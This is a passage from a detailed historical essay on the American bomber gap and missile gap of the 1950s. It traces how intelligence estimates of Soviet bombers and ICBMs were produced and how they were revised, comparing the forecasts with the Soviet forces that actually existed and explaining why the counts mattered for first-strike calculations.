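# The Bomber Gap and the Missile Gap: How Wrong Counts of Soviet Forces Entered First-Strike Calculations

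## Why the number of Soviet bombers and missiles mattered

The bomber gap and the missile gap were two mistaken American beliefs about Soviet nuclear forces. From about 1955 to 1957, many officials in Washington expected the Soviet Union soon to have more long-range jet bombers than the United States. From about 1957 to 1961, they expected it to take a wide lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles able to reach the other superpower's territory. Neither lead appeared. *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Garthoff's history of the CIA's work, puts the Soviet heavy bomber force at no more than 150 aircraft plus 50 tankers, compared with the 700 to 800 projected in the estimates. It also reports that four ICBMs were deployed in 1961, whereas a December 1957 estimate had allowed for up to 500.

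Governments choose weapons based on the forces they expect to face, so errors of that size would have mattered in any arms race. They mattered more in this one because American analysts worried that a surprise attack might destroy the American bombers before they left the ground. To work out whether it could, the analysts needed an estimate of how many bombers and missiles the Soviets had.

### Striking first and striking second

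A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. The victim's second-strike force consists of the weapons it could still use to retaliate after such an attack.

Suppose two countries, North and South, each have 60 bombers, parked three to an airfield on 20 airfields, and each knows where the other's airfields are. One bomb destroys an airfield and everything parked on it, but only one bomber in three gets past the defences. If North sends all 60 bombers without warning, 20 get through, one for each of South's airfields, and South has no bombers left to retaliate with. South could do the same to North. Because attacking first prevents retaliation and waiting risks losing everything, each side has a reason to attack in a crisis. Knowing that the other side has the same reason gives each side a further reason to attack.

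Now suppose South keeps a third of its bombers ready to take off before an attack arrives. North's strike destroys 40 aircraft, but 20 escape, and six or seven of those will reach their targets in North. If North's leaders consider that damage unacceptable, they no longer gain by attacking. First-strike stability exists when neither country, given what it believes about the forces, expects to gain by attacking first.

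A wrong count does harm by distorting those beliefs. In the original airfield example, with no aircraft on alert, if North really has only 30 bombers, a surprise attack would land about ten bombs and leave South with ten airfields and 30 bombers. But if South's intelligence service reports that North has 60 bombers, South's leaders will conclude that they have no second-strike force. They may spend heavily to get one, and in a bad enough crisis they may also consider striking first, against an opponent that could not have disarmed them.

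RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) applied this reasoning to American bombers. RAND was a research corporation working for the Air Force, where the strategist Albert Wohlstetter was the argument's best-known advocate. Its analysts thought it a mistake to compare the two air forces plane for plane. They argued that a large but unprotected American force would let the Soviet Union win if and only if it struck first, and so would invite the attack it was supposed to deter. They added that both countries could protect their forces, and they called the possibility of protecting America's own the most important element of stability. If they were right, the ratio of Soviet to American bombers mattered little compared with the ratio of Soviet weapons to American targets.

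### Bombers on the ground

Those targets belonged mostly to Strategic Air Command (SAC), the US Air Force command that held the long-range nuclear bombers and, later, the land-based missiles. The *Presentation by McMillan to Eisenhower*, a briefing for the president, counted only about 40 places in the United States that a Soviet attacker would have to hit: every SAC air base, the key air defence installations and every missile base. McMillan expected the number to grow to about 140. Bomber bases are also easy to destroy because aircraft stand in the open. RAND pointed out that one atom bomb from even an obsolete bomber could wreck a great many modern jets.

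Warning could save the aircraft. Soviet bombers would need hours to reach the United States, and radar might detect them well before they arrived. But RAND's analysts found large gaps in radar coverage and thought SAC was too slow to use the warning it did get. An ICBM would take about half an hour, and some of that time would pass before anyone detected the launch. Time's *The Power For Now* reported an Air Force estimate that the country was likely to have no more than 15 minutes' warning.

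SAC's main answer was ground alert, which meant keeping some bombers loaded and fuelled with crews close by. It began on 1 October 1957. According to the command's own history, Strategic Air Command (1991), 11 percent of its 1,528 bombers and 766 tankers stood on alert that year, and the share did not reach the planned one-third until 1960. The first alert force was also slower than the public was told. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, told the press in November 1957 that crews could take off within 15 minutes. A top-secret SAC report, which survives in transcript, describes 129 bombers on alert on the first day, with the last of those in the United States airborne within two hours. That might have been fast enough against bombers that radar had detected far away, but it was too slow against a missile.

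The command also broke up B-52 wings of 45 bombers into groups of 15 and moved them to separate bases. Each added base increased the number of weapons an attacker needed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Air Command* reported that the alert forces occupied more than fifty American bases by September 1960, up from about forty a year earlier.

Some people in the government doubted that the danger was as simple as the missile counts suggested. *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'*, a CIA memorandum from the period, set out the conditions that the feared attack would have to meet. The Soviet Union had to have enough missiles on launchers by 1961 or 1962, which the memorandum judged unlikely. The missiles had to reach every SAC base at the same moment and with perfect surprise. The surviving bombers had to be few enough for Soviet air defences to stop them, or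 at least to limit the damage to a level Soviet planners would accept. The number of missiles was only one of these conditions, but the others could hardly be met without enough missiles.

### Who made the estimates

Several agencies estimated that number, and they often disagreed. The Air Force, Army, Navy and State Department each had an intelligence branch. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), founded in 1947, was supposed to coordinate their work, but before the mid-1950s it had little authority over military questions. Garthoff describes a general understanding that each service would take primary responsibility for intelligence in its own field. In *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study published by the CIA, Bird and Bird point to National Security Council directives that confined the agency to economic and scientific work and told the services to supply military intelligence.

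The US Air Force was the main judge of how many bombers the Soviet air force had, and it also had to ask Congress for bombers of its own. Bird and Bird find it unsurprising that the worst exaggerations came from the service likely to benefit from them. The CIA came to the subject indirectly. Steury (1996) explains in *Intentions and Capabilities* that it began by challenging the military agencies on economic grounds, which were relevant to bombers and missiles because factories had to produce them.

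The agencies issued their agreed judgment on a question as a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), with any dissents printed as footnotes. CIA's *How National Intelligence Estimates Are Made*, written in the early 1960s, describes the procedure. Staff in the CIA's Office of National Estimates first listed the questions. Representatives of the agencies met to divide them up, with the State Department normally taking the political and economic questions and the services the military ones. Each agency sent in written answers, and the staff turned these into a draft under the Board of National Estimates, a group of ten to fifteen senior people, many of them academics. The representatives then went through the draft word by word, which could take twenty or more day-long sessions for a hard paper. Finally, the heads of the agencies met as the US Intelligence Board (until 1958, the Intelligence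 Advisory Committee) to consider it.

An agency head who still disagreed wrote a footnote. The main text gave the view of the Director of Central Intelligence, who ran the CIA and was responsible for the whole document, so any other view appeared as a dissent from his. The opening pages of one estimate, CIA (1960), list the intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force among those who concurred on 9 February 1960. Agency heads could concur and still add footnotes, which Steury insists were as much a part of the judgment as the main text. The agencies produced a shorter paper, the Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE), for urgent or highly topical matters.

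### What the Soviet Union could build, would build and had

A figure for Soviet missiles could mean at least three things: the number the Soviet Union could build if it strained every resource, the number it would probably build, or the number it already had. People who quoted the estimates did not always distinguish between these numbers, which could differ greatly.

One *National Intelligence Estimate* in the State Department's published records described a large missile force that the Soviet Union could have by mid-1961, but did not forecast it. Reaching that size would require a crash programme, which would take resources from other Soviet priorities and was likely to provoke American countermeasures. The estimators saw no sign of such a programme. They thought the Soviet Union was probably aiming to build, at an early date, a substantial force large enough to deter and to attack pre-emptively.

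The figure for the present force was also an inference. In a later *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1960, also from the State Department's records, the agencies reported that after re-examining all the evidence on Soviet ICBMs, they had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify any operational launch site away from the test range. They still estimated that the Soviet Union had "a few—say 10" missiles from series production at the start of that year. The number of missiles built does not determine how many could be fired in a first salvo, because that also depends on the number of launchers, the sites from which missiles can be fired.

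According to the CIA's account of the procedure, nearly all dissents concerned the unknowable future rather than things the agencies could in principle know. The missile estimates fit this poorly. Bird and Bird describe an August 1960 estimate in which the Air Force gave quite different figures from the Army and Navy for that same summer, when the true figures were knowable in principle but nobody in Washington yet knew them.

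Analysts had so little evidence that they had to choose whether to risk estimating too high or too low. According to Garthoff, nobody directly asked whether policy should deal with the most likely threat or the most dangerous one, and intelligence officers often settled the question themselves by hedging towards the worst plausible case. They reasoned that an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more protection than necessary. This makes sense if leaders use the estimate only to decide how well to protect their bombers, but less so if they also use it to judge whether it is safe to wait in a crisis, as South's leaders had to. Garthoff adds that the estimators rarely considered that Soviet programmes might partly be reactions to American ones, in which case responding to an exaggerated threat could help to create a real one.

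### A closed country

Soviet secrecy left Western analysts with little evidence. Foreigners could not enter most of the country, the authorities watched even visiting communists, and a Soviet citizen who talked to a Westerner risked the attention of the secret police. Bird and Bird report that for most of the 1950s Western services had no lasting military source inside the Soviet Union with access to the missile programmes. Émigrés and German rocket scientists returning from Soviet captivity could describe earlier work but knew little about the work then under way. Using radar in Turkey, analysts could follow test flights from one missile range and learn something about how the missiles performed, but they could not learn how many were ready elsewhere.

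From 1956 the CIA's U-2 aircraft photographed only the strips of land beneath their routes. Howard Stoertz, a former CIA analyst, described the problem in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986). Analysts had to search a great deal of territory, in a country with a huge transport network, to judge the size of a missile programme with some confidence, and the U-2 could not cover that much.

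American planners knew less about Soviet weapons programmes than Soviet planners knew about American ones. In NIE 11-8-59, the *National Intelligence Estimate* on Soviet strategic attack, from the State Department's records, the agencies assumed that Soviet planners could work out American programmes with fair accuracy from open sources. American planners had no comparable sources on Soviet programmes.

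The dates below come mainly from Bird and Bird and Garthoff.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May 1954 | A new Soviet heavy jet bomber flies over Moscow in the May Day parade |
| 5 October 1954 | US agencies issue their first NIE on Soviet guided missiles |
| 1 September 1956 | RAND issues its report on the vulnerability of SAC |
| 26 August 1957 | The Soviet Union announces a successful ICBM test |
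| 1 October 1957 | SAC begins ground alert |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik, the first artificial satellite |
| 10 December 1957 | SNIE 11-10-57 opens the missile gap controversy |
| 1958 | Fear of a bomber gap fades |
| 5 February 1959 | The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claims mass production of ICBMs |
| 31 October 1959 | SAC places the first American ICBM on alert |
| 1 May 1960 | Soviet air defences shoot down a U-2 |
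| August 1960 | The first successful Corona reconnaissance satellite returns photographs |
| June 1961 | NIE 11-8-61 still projects a large Soviet ICBM force |
| September 1961 | NIE 11-8/1-61 sharply lowers the count |

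## The bomber estimates, 1954–1958

In 1954 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 heavy jet bombers by the middle of 1959, according to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of the period. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations*, issued in March 1956, forecast 400 by the same date, along with 300 turboprop bombers of intercontinental range. The jet was the Myasishchev M-4, which Western analysts called the Bison and compared with the American B-52. The turboprop was the Tupolev Tu-95, or Bear. Older Soviet bombers could just reach North America but lacked the fuel to return, so American alarm centred on the two newer types.

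### Bisons over Moscow

The Bison first appeared in public at the May Day parade of 1954. In a chapter reprinted by Bird and Bird, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that American air attachés secretly watched the May Day rehearsal in April and reported at least twelve Bisons in the air, perhaps twenty. Air Force analysts reasoned that a country able to fly that many at once had probably built 25 to 40. Kaplan appears to date the rehearsal to 1954, but April 1955 would fit better with the CIA history, according to which the Soviet Union did not produce the aircraft even in small numbers until 1955.

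The bigger shock came on 13 July 1955, Soviet Aviation Day. In Kaplan's account, the attachés reported a formation of ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine, 28 in all. Air Force analysts again assumed that about twice as many existed. They had a reason for doubling the count, since some of an air force's aircraft are always under repair or otherwise out of use.

Accounts of that day conflict. According to the CIA history, the same ten bombers appear to have circled the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers took them for at least 20, and analysts then allowed for up to 40, although the ten were apparently the only Bisons built by then. In another common version, ten Bisons flew past and then came back with eight more, so that 18 aircraft looked like 28. Kaplan mentions a second pass only in a note, as a theory that some intelligence analysts proposed years later and nobody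 ever confirmed. The CIA history gives its version only tentatively, and it dates the surprise to Aviation Day in one paragraph and to a May Day display in another.

If the history is right, the analysts counted each aircraft twice and then assumed that an equal number had stayed on the ground, so their estimate was four times the true number. If 28 different bombers flew and these were all the Soviet Union had, as some CIA analysts suspected, the estimate was only twice the true number.

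Firmer evidence came nine months later, on 26 April 1956, when competent observers saw 22 Bisons and 12 Bears in the air together. The sighting sets a minimum for that month but does not show how many Bisons existed the previous July. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), a special estimate of whether the Soviet Union was feeding the agencies false evidence, treats the sighting as one that could not have been faked. Its paragraphs on bombers consider several possible hoaxes but not a repeated fly-past, which fits Kaplan's statement that the idea came later.

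The air show affected the forecast less than its fame suggests. In March 1956 the agencies estimated that the force at the start of that year had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears. Even if they had counted every Bison twice, the starting figure would have been only about 20 aircraft too high, and they were forecasting 400. Kaplan writes that the projections were not based on the attachés' sightings. The sightings seemed to confirm what analysts were calculating from other evidence, mostly about a factory.

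### The Fili plant calculation

One plant, at Fili in Moscow, assembled all the Bisons. Americans could not go in, but they could watch and listen from outside. New bombers took off from the plant's runway for a nearby military airfield and never returned, so an observer who heard an aircraft did not have to wonder whether it was leaving or landing. Kaplan sets out how Air Force analysts turned what they knew about the plant into a forecast:

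1. They measured the buildings on aerial photographs that the Germans had taken during the Second World War, and added any extensions that the attachés reported.
2. They worked out the most efficient use of that floor space, and from it a likely rate of production.
3. They raised the rate over time along a "learning curve", a rule that American aircraft companies used to predict how much faster a factory would work as it gained experience.
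4. They assumed that the plant worked two shifts.
5. They assumed that once Fili reached the peak of its learning curve, within a couple of years, the Soviet Union would have a second plant building Bisons.

The learning curve can greatly affect such a forecast. In its textbook form, each doubling of the number of aircraft built cuts the labour needed for the next one by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is one-fifth, a plant's 64th bomber takes about a quarter of the labour of its first (0.8 multiplied by itself six times is 0.26), and the same workforce can build almost four times as many a month. These numbers are only illustrative, but with such a curve analysts could forecast a steep rise without having seen any rise in production.

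Together these steps produced an estimate of about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. Kaplan reports that the Air Force at one point predicted 600 to 800 Bisons. The agencies' agreed estimates were in the same range. In March 1956 they expected the Soviet Union to produce about 700 Bisons by mid-1959 in order to have 400 in operational units, or about 16 a month for three and a half years. The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the Continental US in Mid-1960* (January 1957) forecast 500 Bisons and 300 Bears for mid-1960.

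The Army's intelligence chief refused to accept those figures and put his arithmetic in a footnote. To grow from 40 Bisons in October 1956 to 500 in mid-1960, the force would have to gain more than ten aircraft a month. The evidence suggested that the Soviet Union was building two or three a month, a rate that had been roughly constant for some time. To reach 500, it would soon have to convert factories that were building other aircraft, then run every plant at or near its maximum rate. He wanted the estimate to give ranges of 180 to 500 Bisons and 240 to 300 Bears, with the lower figures based on production continuing at its current rate.

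A Bison on a round trip from a forward base could reach about twice as much of the United States if a tanker refuelled it once on the way. The agencies calculated that 500 Bisons would need some 350 suitable tankers, and they knew of none in service or in production. They expected the Soviet Union to build the bombers first and to have perhaps 150 tankers by mid-1960. The Army's chief also objected to this assumption. He thought Soviet planners were more likely to build bombers and tankers in proportion, which would leave less factory space for bombers.

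### A requirement for 500

The agencies kept the higher figure because they also reasoned from what they thought the Soviet Union needed. Kaplan reports that, according to American targeting studies, an attacker would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to strike the military and urban-industrial targets that Soviet planners supposedly wanted to destroy. He argues that analysts then accepted whatever evidence seemed to fit this aim and discounted the rest.

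Kaplan's evidence is the target studies, but the estimates also support his description of the reasoning. In March 1956 and January 1957 the agencies wrote that they could not forecast three years ahead from present evidence alone, and that they had also relied on judgments of how Soviet leaders might assess their future requirements. In January they defended the figure of 800 heavy bombers partly as consistent with estimated Soviet requirements for a general war, including a nuclear attack on the United States. Four months later, in their study of deception, they wrote that the forecast rested "more on deduction and argument, and less on tangible evidence" than an estimate of the present force. They had deduced that the Soviet Union needed a powerful intercontinental striking force, that for some years only bombers could provide one, and that it would therefore build heavy bombers.

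The calculation from floor space and the calculation from targets both came out near 500, but their agreement was only weak evidence for either. The floor-space calculation assumed a second shift and a second plant that nobody had observed. Without the extra shift, Fili's output would have been roughly half as large, and without the extra plant the whole force would have had to come from Fili. Analysts who already believed that the Soviet Union needed 500 bombers had a reason to fill these gaps with assumptions that produced 500.

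The government's use of the result was also circular. The agencies wrote the January 1957 estimate for a study of how badly the Soviet Union could damage the United States in a nuclear attack. They calculated that about 910 Soviet bombers of all types could arrive over their target areas in mid-1960, before any losses to American defences. They expected so many heavy bombers partly because they believed Soviet leaders wanted to be able to carry out such an attack, so the total was not independent evidence that Soviet leaders were preparing for one.

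In March 1956 the agencies had warned in the main text about this weakness, saying they could not state with confidence that the Soviet Union would really have these forces. In January 1957 a nearly identical warning appeared only in a footnote. The intelligence chiefs of the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Joint Staff had asked to add it to the text, but the Air Force's intelligence chief had not joined them.

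### Tail numbers

The CIA's economic division challenged the Air Force's figures with a different kind of evidence. A young analyst there, Ed Proctor, was responsible for estimating Soviet military spending, which entitled his staff to the data on bombers. They had already learned to read factory markings by studying other Soviet industries, and a bomber's tail number worked much like a serial number. They could read the tail numbers in a few of the many photographs of the Fili plant that American attachés had taken with long lenses.

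The Air Force assumed that the Fili factory built Bisons in batches of ten. Kaplan reports that Proctor's staff found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. They concluded that each batch contained five aircraft and that the factory had made about half as many as the Air Force thought.

Other markings, which showed when each aircraft was made, supported the same conclusion. About as much time had passed between numbers 22 and 24 as between numbers 24 and 31. If the batches held five aircraft, the plant built two in each interval (23 and 24, then 30 and 31). If they held ten, the plant would have had to build seven aircraft in the second interval, in about the time it had just taken to build two.

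The missing numbers were negative evidence, meaning that a failure to find something was taken as a sign that it did not exist. Such evidence is stronger the more likely one was to find the thing if it existed. Suppose, for example, that the batches really contained ten aircraft, that final digits from 0 to 9 were equally common, and that photographers recorded 15 different bombers independently of one another. Each bomber would have an even chance of a final digit from 0 to 4, so the chance that all 15 did would be (1/2)<sup>15</sup>, or about 1 in 33,000. Kaplan does not give the actual number of sightings, and real sightings were unlikely to be independent, since bombers parked or delivered together may come from the same part of a batch.

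The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to prove batches of five against all the other evidence. Its own estimate fitted the floor space at Fili, the July 1955 air show and the common view of Soviet intentions, whereas the CIA's economists had only an absence of data. The reply was reasonable if there were few independent sightings. If the batches were of ten, the chance that five independent sightings would all show low digits is 1 in 32. Someone who began by thinking batches of ten 100 times as likely as batches of five would still favour ten after those five sightings, by about three to one. After 15 independent sightings, all with low digits, the same person would favour batches of five by more than 300 to one.

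But the Air Force's long list of supporting evidence was weaker than it looked. The floor space showed only what Fili could produce, and the view of Soviet intentions was the very assumption that the tail numbers called into question. Proctor's staff answered that their confidence levels were very high. If they were right, Fili was not running two shifts or working near capacity, and nobody was planning a second plant. They had more trouble explaining the air show, and could suggest only that it was a fluke or that the Soviet Union had flown its entire force.

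The Soviet Union might also have been hiding the missing aircraft. The agencies considered this in their study of deception and thought it unlikely, since a fair amount of evidence from independent sources gave no sign of extra bombers.

Army intelligence sided with the CIA's economists against the Air Force. The two services competed for money, so both had a stake in the estimate. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, hesitated because the Air Force supplied all his data on Soviet bomber production and Proctor's analysts had never studied aircraft before.

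### The U-2 flights of 1956

While the two sides argued, the CIA began to photograph the bomber bases. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, its U-2 aircraft made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that the July missions photographed nine long-range bomber bases and that there were no Bisons at any of them, though the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. Dulles later called the pictures "million-dollar" photography.

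The account claims too much when it says that the photo interpreters could now write "finis" to the controversy. In January 1957 the agencies believed that Soviet Long-Range Aviation had about 27 home bases, so the nine that the flights had covered were about a third of the total. The agencies' figures imply an average of about 23 bombers to a regiment. If each Bison regiment had its own base and the nine bases were a random selection, 100 Bisons would have occupied about four bases, and the flights would have missed all four about 17 percent of the time. Forty Bisons would have occupied about two bases, and the flights would have missed both about 44 percent of the time. On these assumptions, finding no Bisons raised the odds of 40 relative to 100 by a factor of only about two and a half. The flight planners did not choose bases at random, so the evidence could have been stronger or weaker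 than this.

Photographs of airfields also could not show how many bombers the Soviet Union would build over the next four years. The interpreters finished their first evaluation at the end of August 1956, and the forecast of 500 Bisons is dated January 1957.

Secrecy also limited the effect of the photographs. The CIA's Office of Security gave access only to people in designated posts and kept U-2 material out of the agency's publications, so many CIA analysts never saw the evidence. In November 1956, the same year as Senator Stuart Symington's hearings on airpower, the CIA began to issue lower figures for Bison production without giving their source. Officials who knew why the figures had changed could not explain it, and some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money or that the White House had ordered the new ones to reduce spending.

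The U-2 did not create the high forecasts of Soviet bombers, although a popular account says it did. In that account, a pilot photographed 30 Bisons at one airfield on 9 July 1956, and analysts multiplied them by the number of Soviet bomber bases, although the 30 aircraft were the whole Bison force. The inflated total then went into the estimate of November 1957. But the agencies had already forecast 400 Bisons in March 1956, three months before the U-2 flights began. Thirty Bisons at each of 27 bases would have meant about 800 in service, but the estimate for 1 October 1956 was still 40. The estimate of November 1957 also lowered the forecast. A pilot may still have photographed a row of Bisons somewhere other than the nine bases.

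### How the estimates came down

The agencies were slow to abandon their forecast of 800 Soviet heavy bombers by mid-1960 after their own count had begun to contradict it. On 11 March 1957 a CIA official wrote a memorandum titled *Downward Revision of Estimates on Soviet BISON Strength*. In May the Board of National Estimates reviewed the evidence in the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957). The Board believed that Soviet units had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears, whereas the agencies had projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for mid-1957. Soviet production had again fallen behind the estimates, and the Board agreed that this called the forecast into question.

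The Board still advised against an immediate correction. The agencies could probably have agreed at once that there were fewer than 50 aircraft of each type, but the Board thought the future force mattered more and wanted several more months of evidence about it. There were also inconclusive signs that Bison production was at last increasing. And the Board doubted that it was wise to publish a new bomber forecast without the submarine and missile forecasts that normally accompanied it. It proposed to start work early on the bomber section of the annual estimate, which it called critical and contentious. Twelve days after this memorandum, the agencies approved the study of deception, which repeated the forecast of 500 Bisons and 300 Bears.

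The annual estimate, CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957), followed on 12 November. John Eisenhower, the president's son and a member of the White House staff, compared its bomber figures with those of its 1958 successor in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The table combines his comparison with the earlier forecasts. His figures include tankers, which the earlier forecasts leave out.

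| Estimate | Force at about the time of the estimate | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-5-54 (1954) | Not given | About 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 |
| NIE 11-56 (March 1956) | About 40 Bisons and 35 Bears | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959 |
| NIE 11-4-56 (August 1956) | About 40 Bisons and 40 Bears built | About 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957 |
| SNIE 11-6-57 (January 1957) | 40 Bisons and 35 Bears | 500 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1960 |
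| NIE 11-4-57 (November 1957) | 90–150 heavy bombers and tankers | 400–600 in 1960 |
| NIE 11-4-58 (1958) | 100–125 heavy bombers and tankers | 100–200 in 1960 |

The figures in the middle column barely change between early 1956 and early 1957, but the forecast rises. By 1958 the agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union had probably decided within the previous year or so not to expand its heavy bomber force quickly with existing models.

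Kaplan credits the change to the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, which he thinks let the agencies drop the bomber forecast without giving up their beliefs about Soviet aims, because they could now expect the same threat from missiles, and they even kept the number 500. The dates only partly support this. The Board had doubted the bomber forecast five months before Sputnik, and the estimate issued a month after the launch still allowed for 400 to 600 aircraft. The steep cut came in 1958, after another year's evidence of low production, though Sputnik may have made it easier to accept.

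The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons, according to the CIA history. It seems never to have been satisfied with the aircraft, and it converted many of them to tankers. The Bear was a success. Long-Range Aviation kept about 100 in service throughout the Cold War, and the Soviet Navy received others for reconnaissance and anti-submarine work. The January 1957 forecast for mid-1960 was more than five times the number of Bisons ever built, and even the Army's lower figure of 180 was nearly twice as many. The agencies had thought the Soviet Union unlikely to cut back its heavy bombers until it had a substantial force of working ICBMs. Instead, it had few bombers or missiles that could reach the United States for several years.

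## The missile estimates, 1957–1961

In March 1957 American intelligence agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM. They assumed that it was, and in NIE 11-5-57 they expected the missile to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. This was a good guess, since the first Soviet launchers became operational in mid-1960, according to the CIA history.

The agencies' estimate got worse after they received real evidence. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In SNIE 11-10-57, issued on 10 December, the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have its first operational ICBM force between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They also thought the programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a "crash" effort.

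### Ten, 100 and 500 missiles

The agencies did not know how large a force the Soviet Union wanted, so in December 1957 they picked two sizes and estimated when it could reach each. They defined a "first operational capability" as ten prototype ICBMs with trained units at completed launching sites, and a "substantial" capability as 500. They called both definitions arbitrary. They thought the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years. On that schedule it would have 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962.

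This statement literally described only what Soviet industry could do. But the agencies also wrote that they expected the Soviet Union to seek a substantial ICBM capability as rapidly as possible, and they had just defined "substantial" as 500, so readers could combine the two statements into a forecast of 500 missiles.

NIE 11-5-58, issued in August 1958, kept the same numbers but moved the date for the first ten missiles to 1959. That put 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or at the latest in 1962. A footnote in the State Department's published text, *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, says that 100 and 500 were arbitrary measures of capacity and not "an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles". The agencies also admitted that they had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

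Kaplan thinks the agencies took the figure of 500 from the bomber estimates. He dates its first use for missiles to the estimate of 12 November 1957, in which the agencies said the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme.

But the same estimate still forecast hundreds of heavy bombers, so for some months the agencies expected both the bombers and the missiles. Kaplan could be right, though, that the old reasoning about Soviet requirements had made 500 a familiar number.

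### The slow test flights

Western radar could track Soviet missile tests, and by August 1958 the CIA had counted only six of ICBMs. That month Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas ICBM, told Allen Dulles that the count could not be right. According to Kaplan, Lanphier reasoned from Convair's experience that a missile needed at least twenty test flights before it was ready, and that building the launch sites took more time after that. If the Soviets were going to have 100 ICBMs by 1959 or 1960, he argued, they must already have flown far more than six. Lanphier concluded that Dulles's own staff were misleading him.

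An interagency committee looked for the missing flights and found none. It suspected that Lanphier's sources had included tests of shorter-range missiles. His argument was good, but it could also support the opposite conclusion. If the count of six was right, the forecast of 100 missiles was wrong. Kaplan writes that Dulles and his staff came to accept this conclusion over the following months, but reluctantly, because they had nothing to replace the forecast.

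Dulles used the Hyland panel, a group of outside experts named after Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, to review the missile evidence. Several members ran American missile programmes. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter 2011), a CIA history written in the early 1970s, describes how the panel used the record of Soviet ICBM tests. In November 1958 the panel knew of ten tests and expected another 20 to 30 by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15 more.

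The panel concluded from this shortfall that the Soviet programme was "deliberate", a sharp break with the earlier belief in a crash effort. It expected the Soviet Union to deploy only about ten ICBMs in the short term, but still thought as many as 400 to 500 could be operational by late 1962.

The panel could be right about the pace and badly wrong about the eventual force because test flights mainly show when a missile might be ready and are much weaker evidence of how many a government will buy. By August 1959 the Soviet Union had flown 25 tests, more than Convair's minimum of twenty, so the test record no longer gave any reason to rule out deployment. In NIE 11-5-59, issued that November, the agencies accepted the panel's view of the pace and set 1 January 1960 as the date of the first operational missiles, but they did not forecast the size of the force.

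### Missiles and launchers

NIE 11-8-59, formally agreed on 9 February 1960, was the first estimate to use the number of missiles on launchers as its main measure. Secondary accounts often confuse this number with the total number of missiles, which was larger because some missiles would be in reserve or on their way to a site.

The Air Force's dissent in that estimate shows how much confusion this can cause. Its intelligence chief expected about 250 Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961, with 185 of them on launchers. The main text gave 140 to 200 on launchers. The Air Force's launcher figure fell within that range, and its real disagreement was about later years. But someone who compares the Air Force's total of 250 with the main text's 140 to 200 will mistakenly see a large disagreement about 1961.

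In August 1960 the agencies issued NIE 11-8-60, in which they could no longer agree even on a forecast for 1961. The estimate charted three possible Soviet missile programmes. Dulles preferred Program A, the Air Force chose the larger Program B, and the Army and Navy chose the much smaller Program C. The State Department, the Joint Staff and the Defense Secretary's representative favoured a level between A and B. The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes. In June 1961 the agencies lowered their figures in NIE 11-8-61, again with dissents.

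The table compares these projections with the number of launchers that analysts later calculated from the whole Soviet programme of the 1960s. The figures come from Parkinson and Potter and from Bird and Bird. The February 1960 figures are for missiles on launchers, but for the other two estimates the histories give only ICBMs deployed or in the force. A dash means the histories give no figure.

| Estimate and agency | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
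|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main text | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960, Dulles (Program A) | between B and C | between B and C | — | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force (Program B) | 35 | about 200 | — | 700 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy (Program C) | a few | about 50 | — | 200 |
| June 1961, main text | — | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
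| June 1961, State Department | — | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June 1961, Army and Navy | — | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961, Air Force | — | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **4** | **38** | **91** |

Kaplan writes that in the estimate of February 1960 the Army and Navy predicted only 50 missiles for mid-1961, 125 for mid-1962 and 200 for mid-1963. Parkinson and Potter report that in February the two services favoured the low end of the agreed range, which was 140 launchers for mid-1961. Kaplan's figures match Program C, so he has probably dated the services' August dissent six months too early.

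The errors were greatest for the nearest dates. In February 1960 the agencies expected 35 to 50 times as many launchers in mid-1961 as the Soviet Union turned out to have. Their forecast for mid-1963 was too high by a factor of four or five. The later forecast was closer because the Soviet Union did eventually build a sizeable force, though with a different missile. But 1961 mattered most to American planners because the agencies had concluded that the Soviet Union would have its best opportunity that year to gain a decided advantage by deploying ICBMs quickly.

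### The wrong missile

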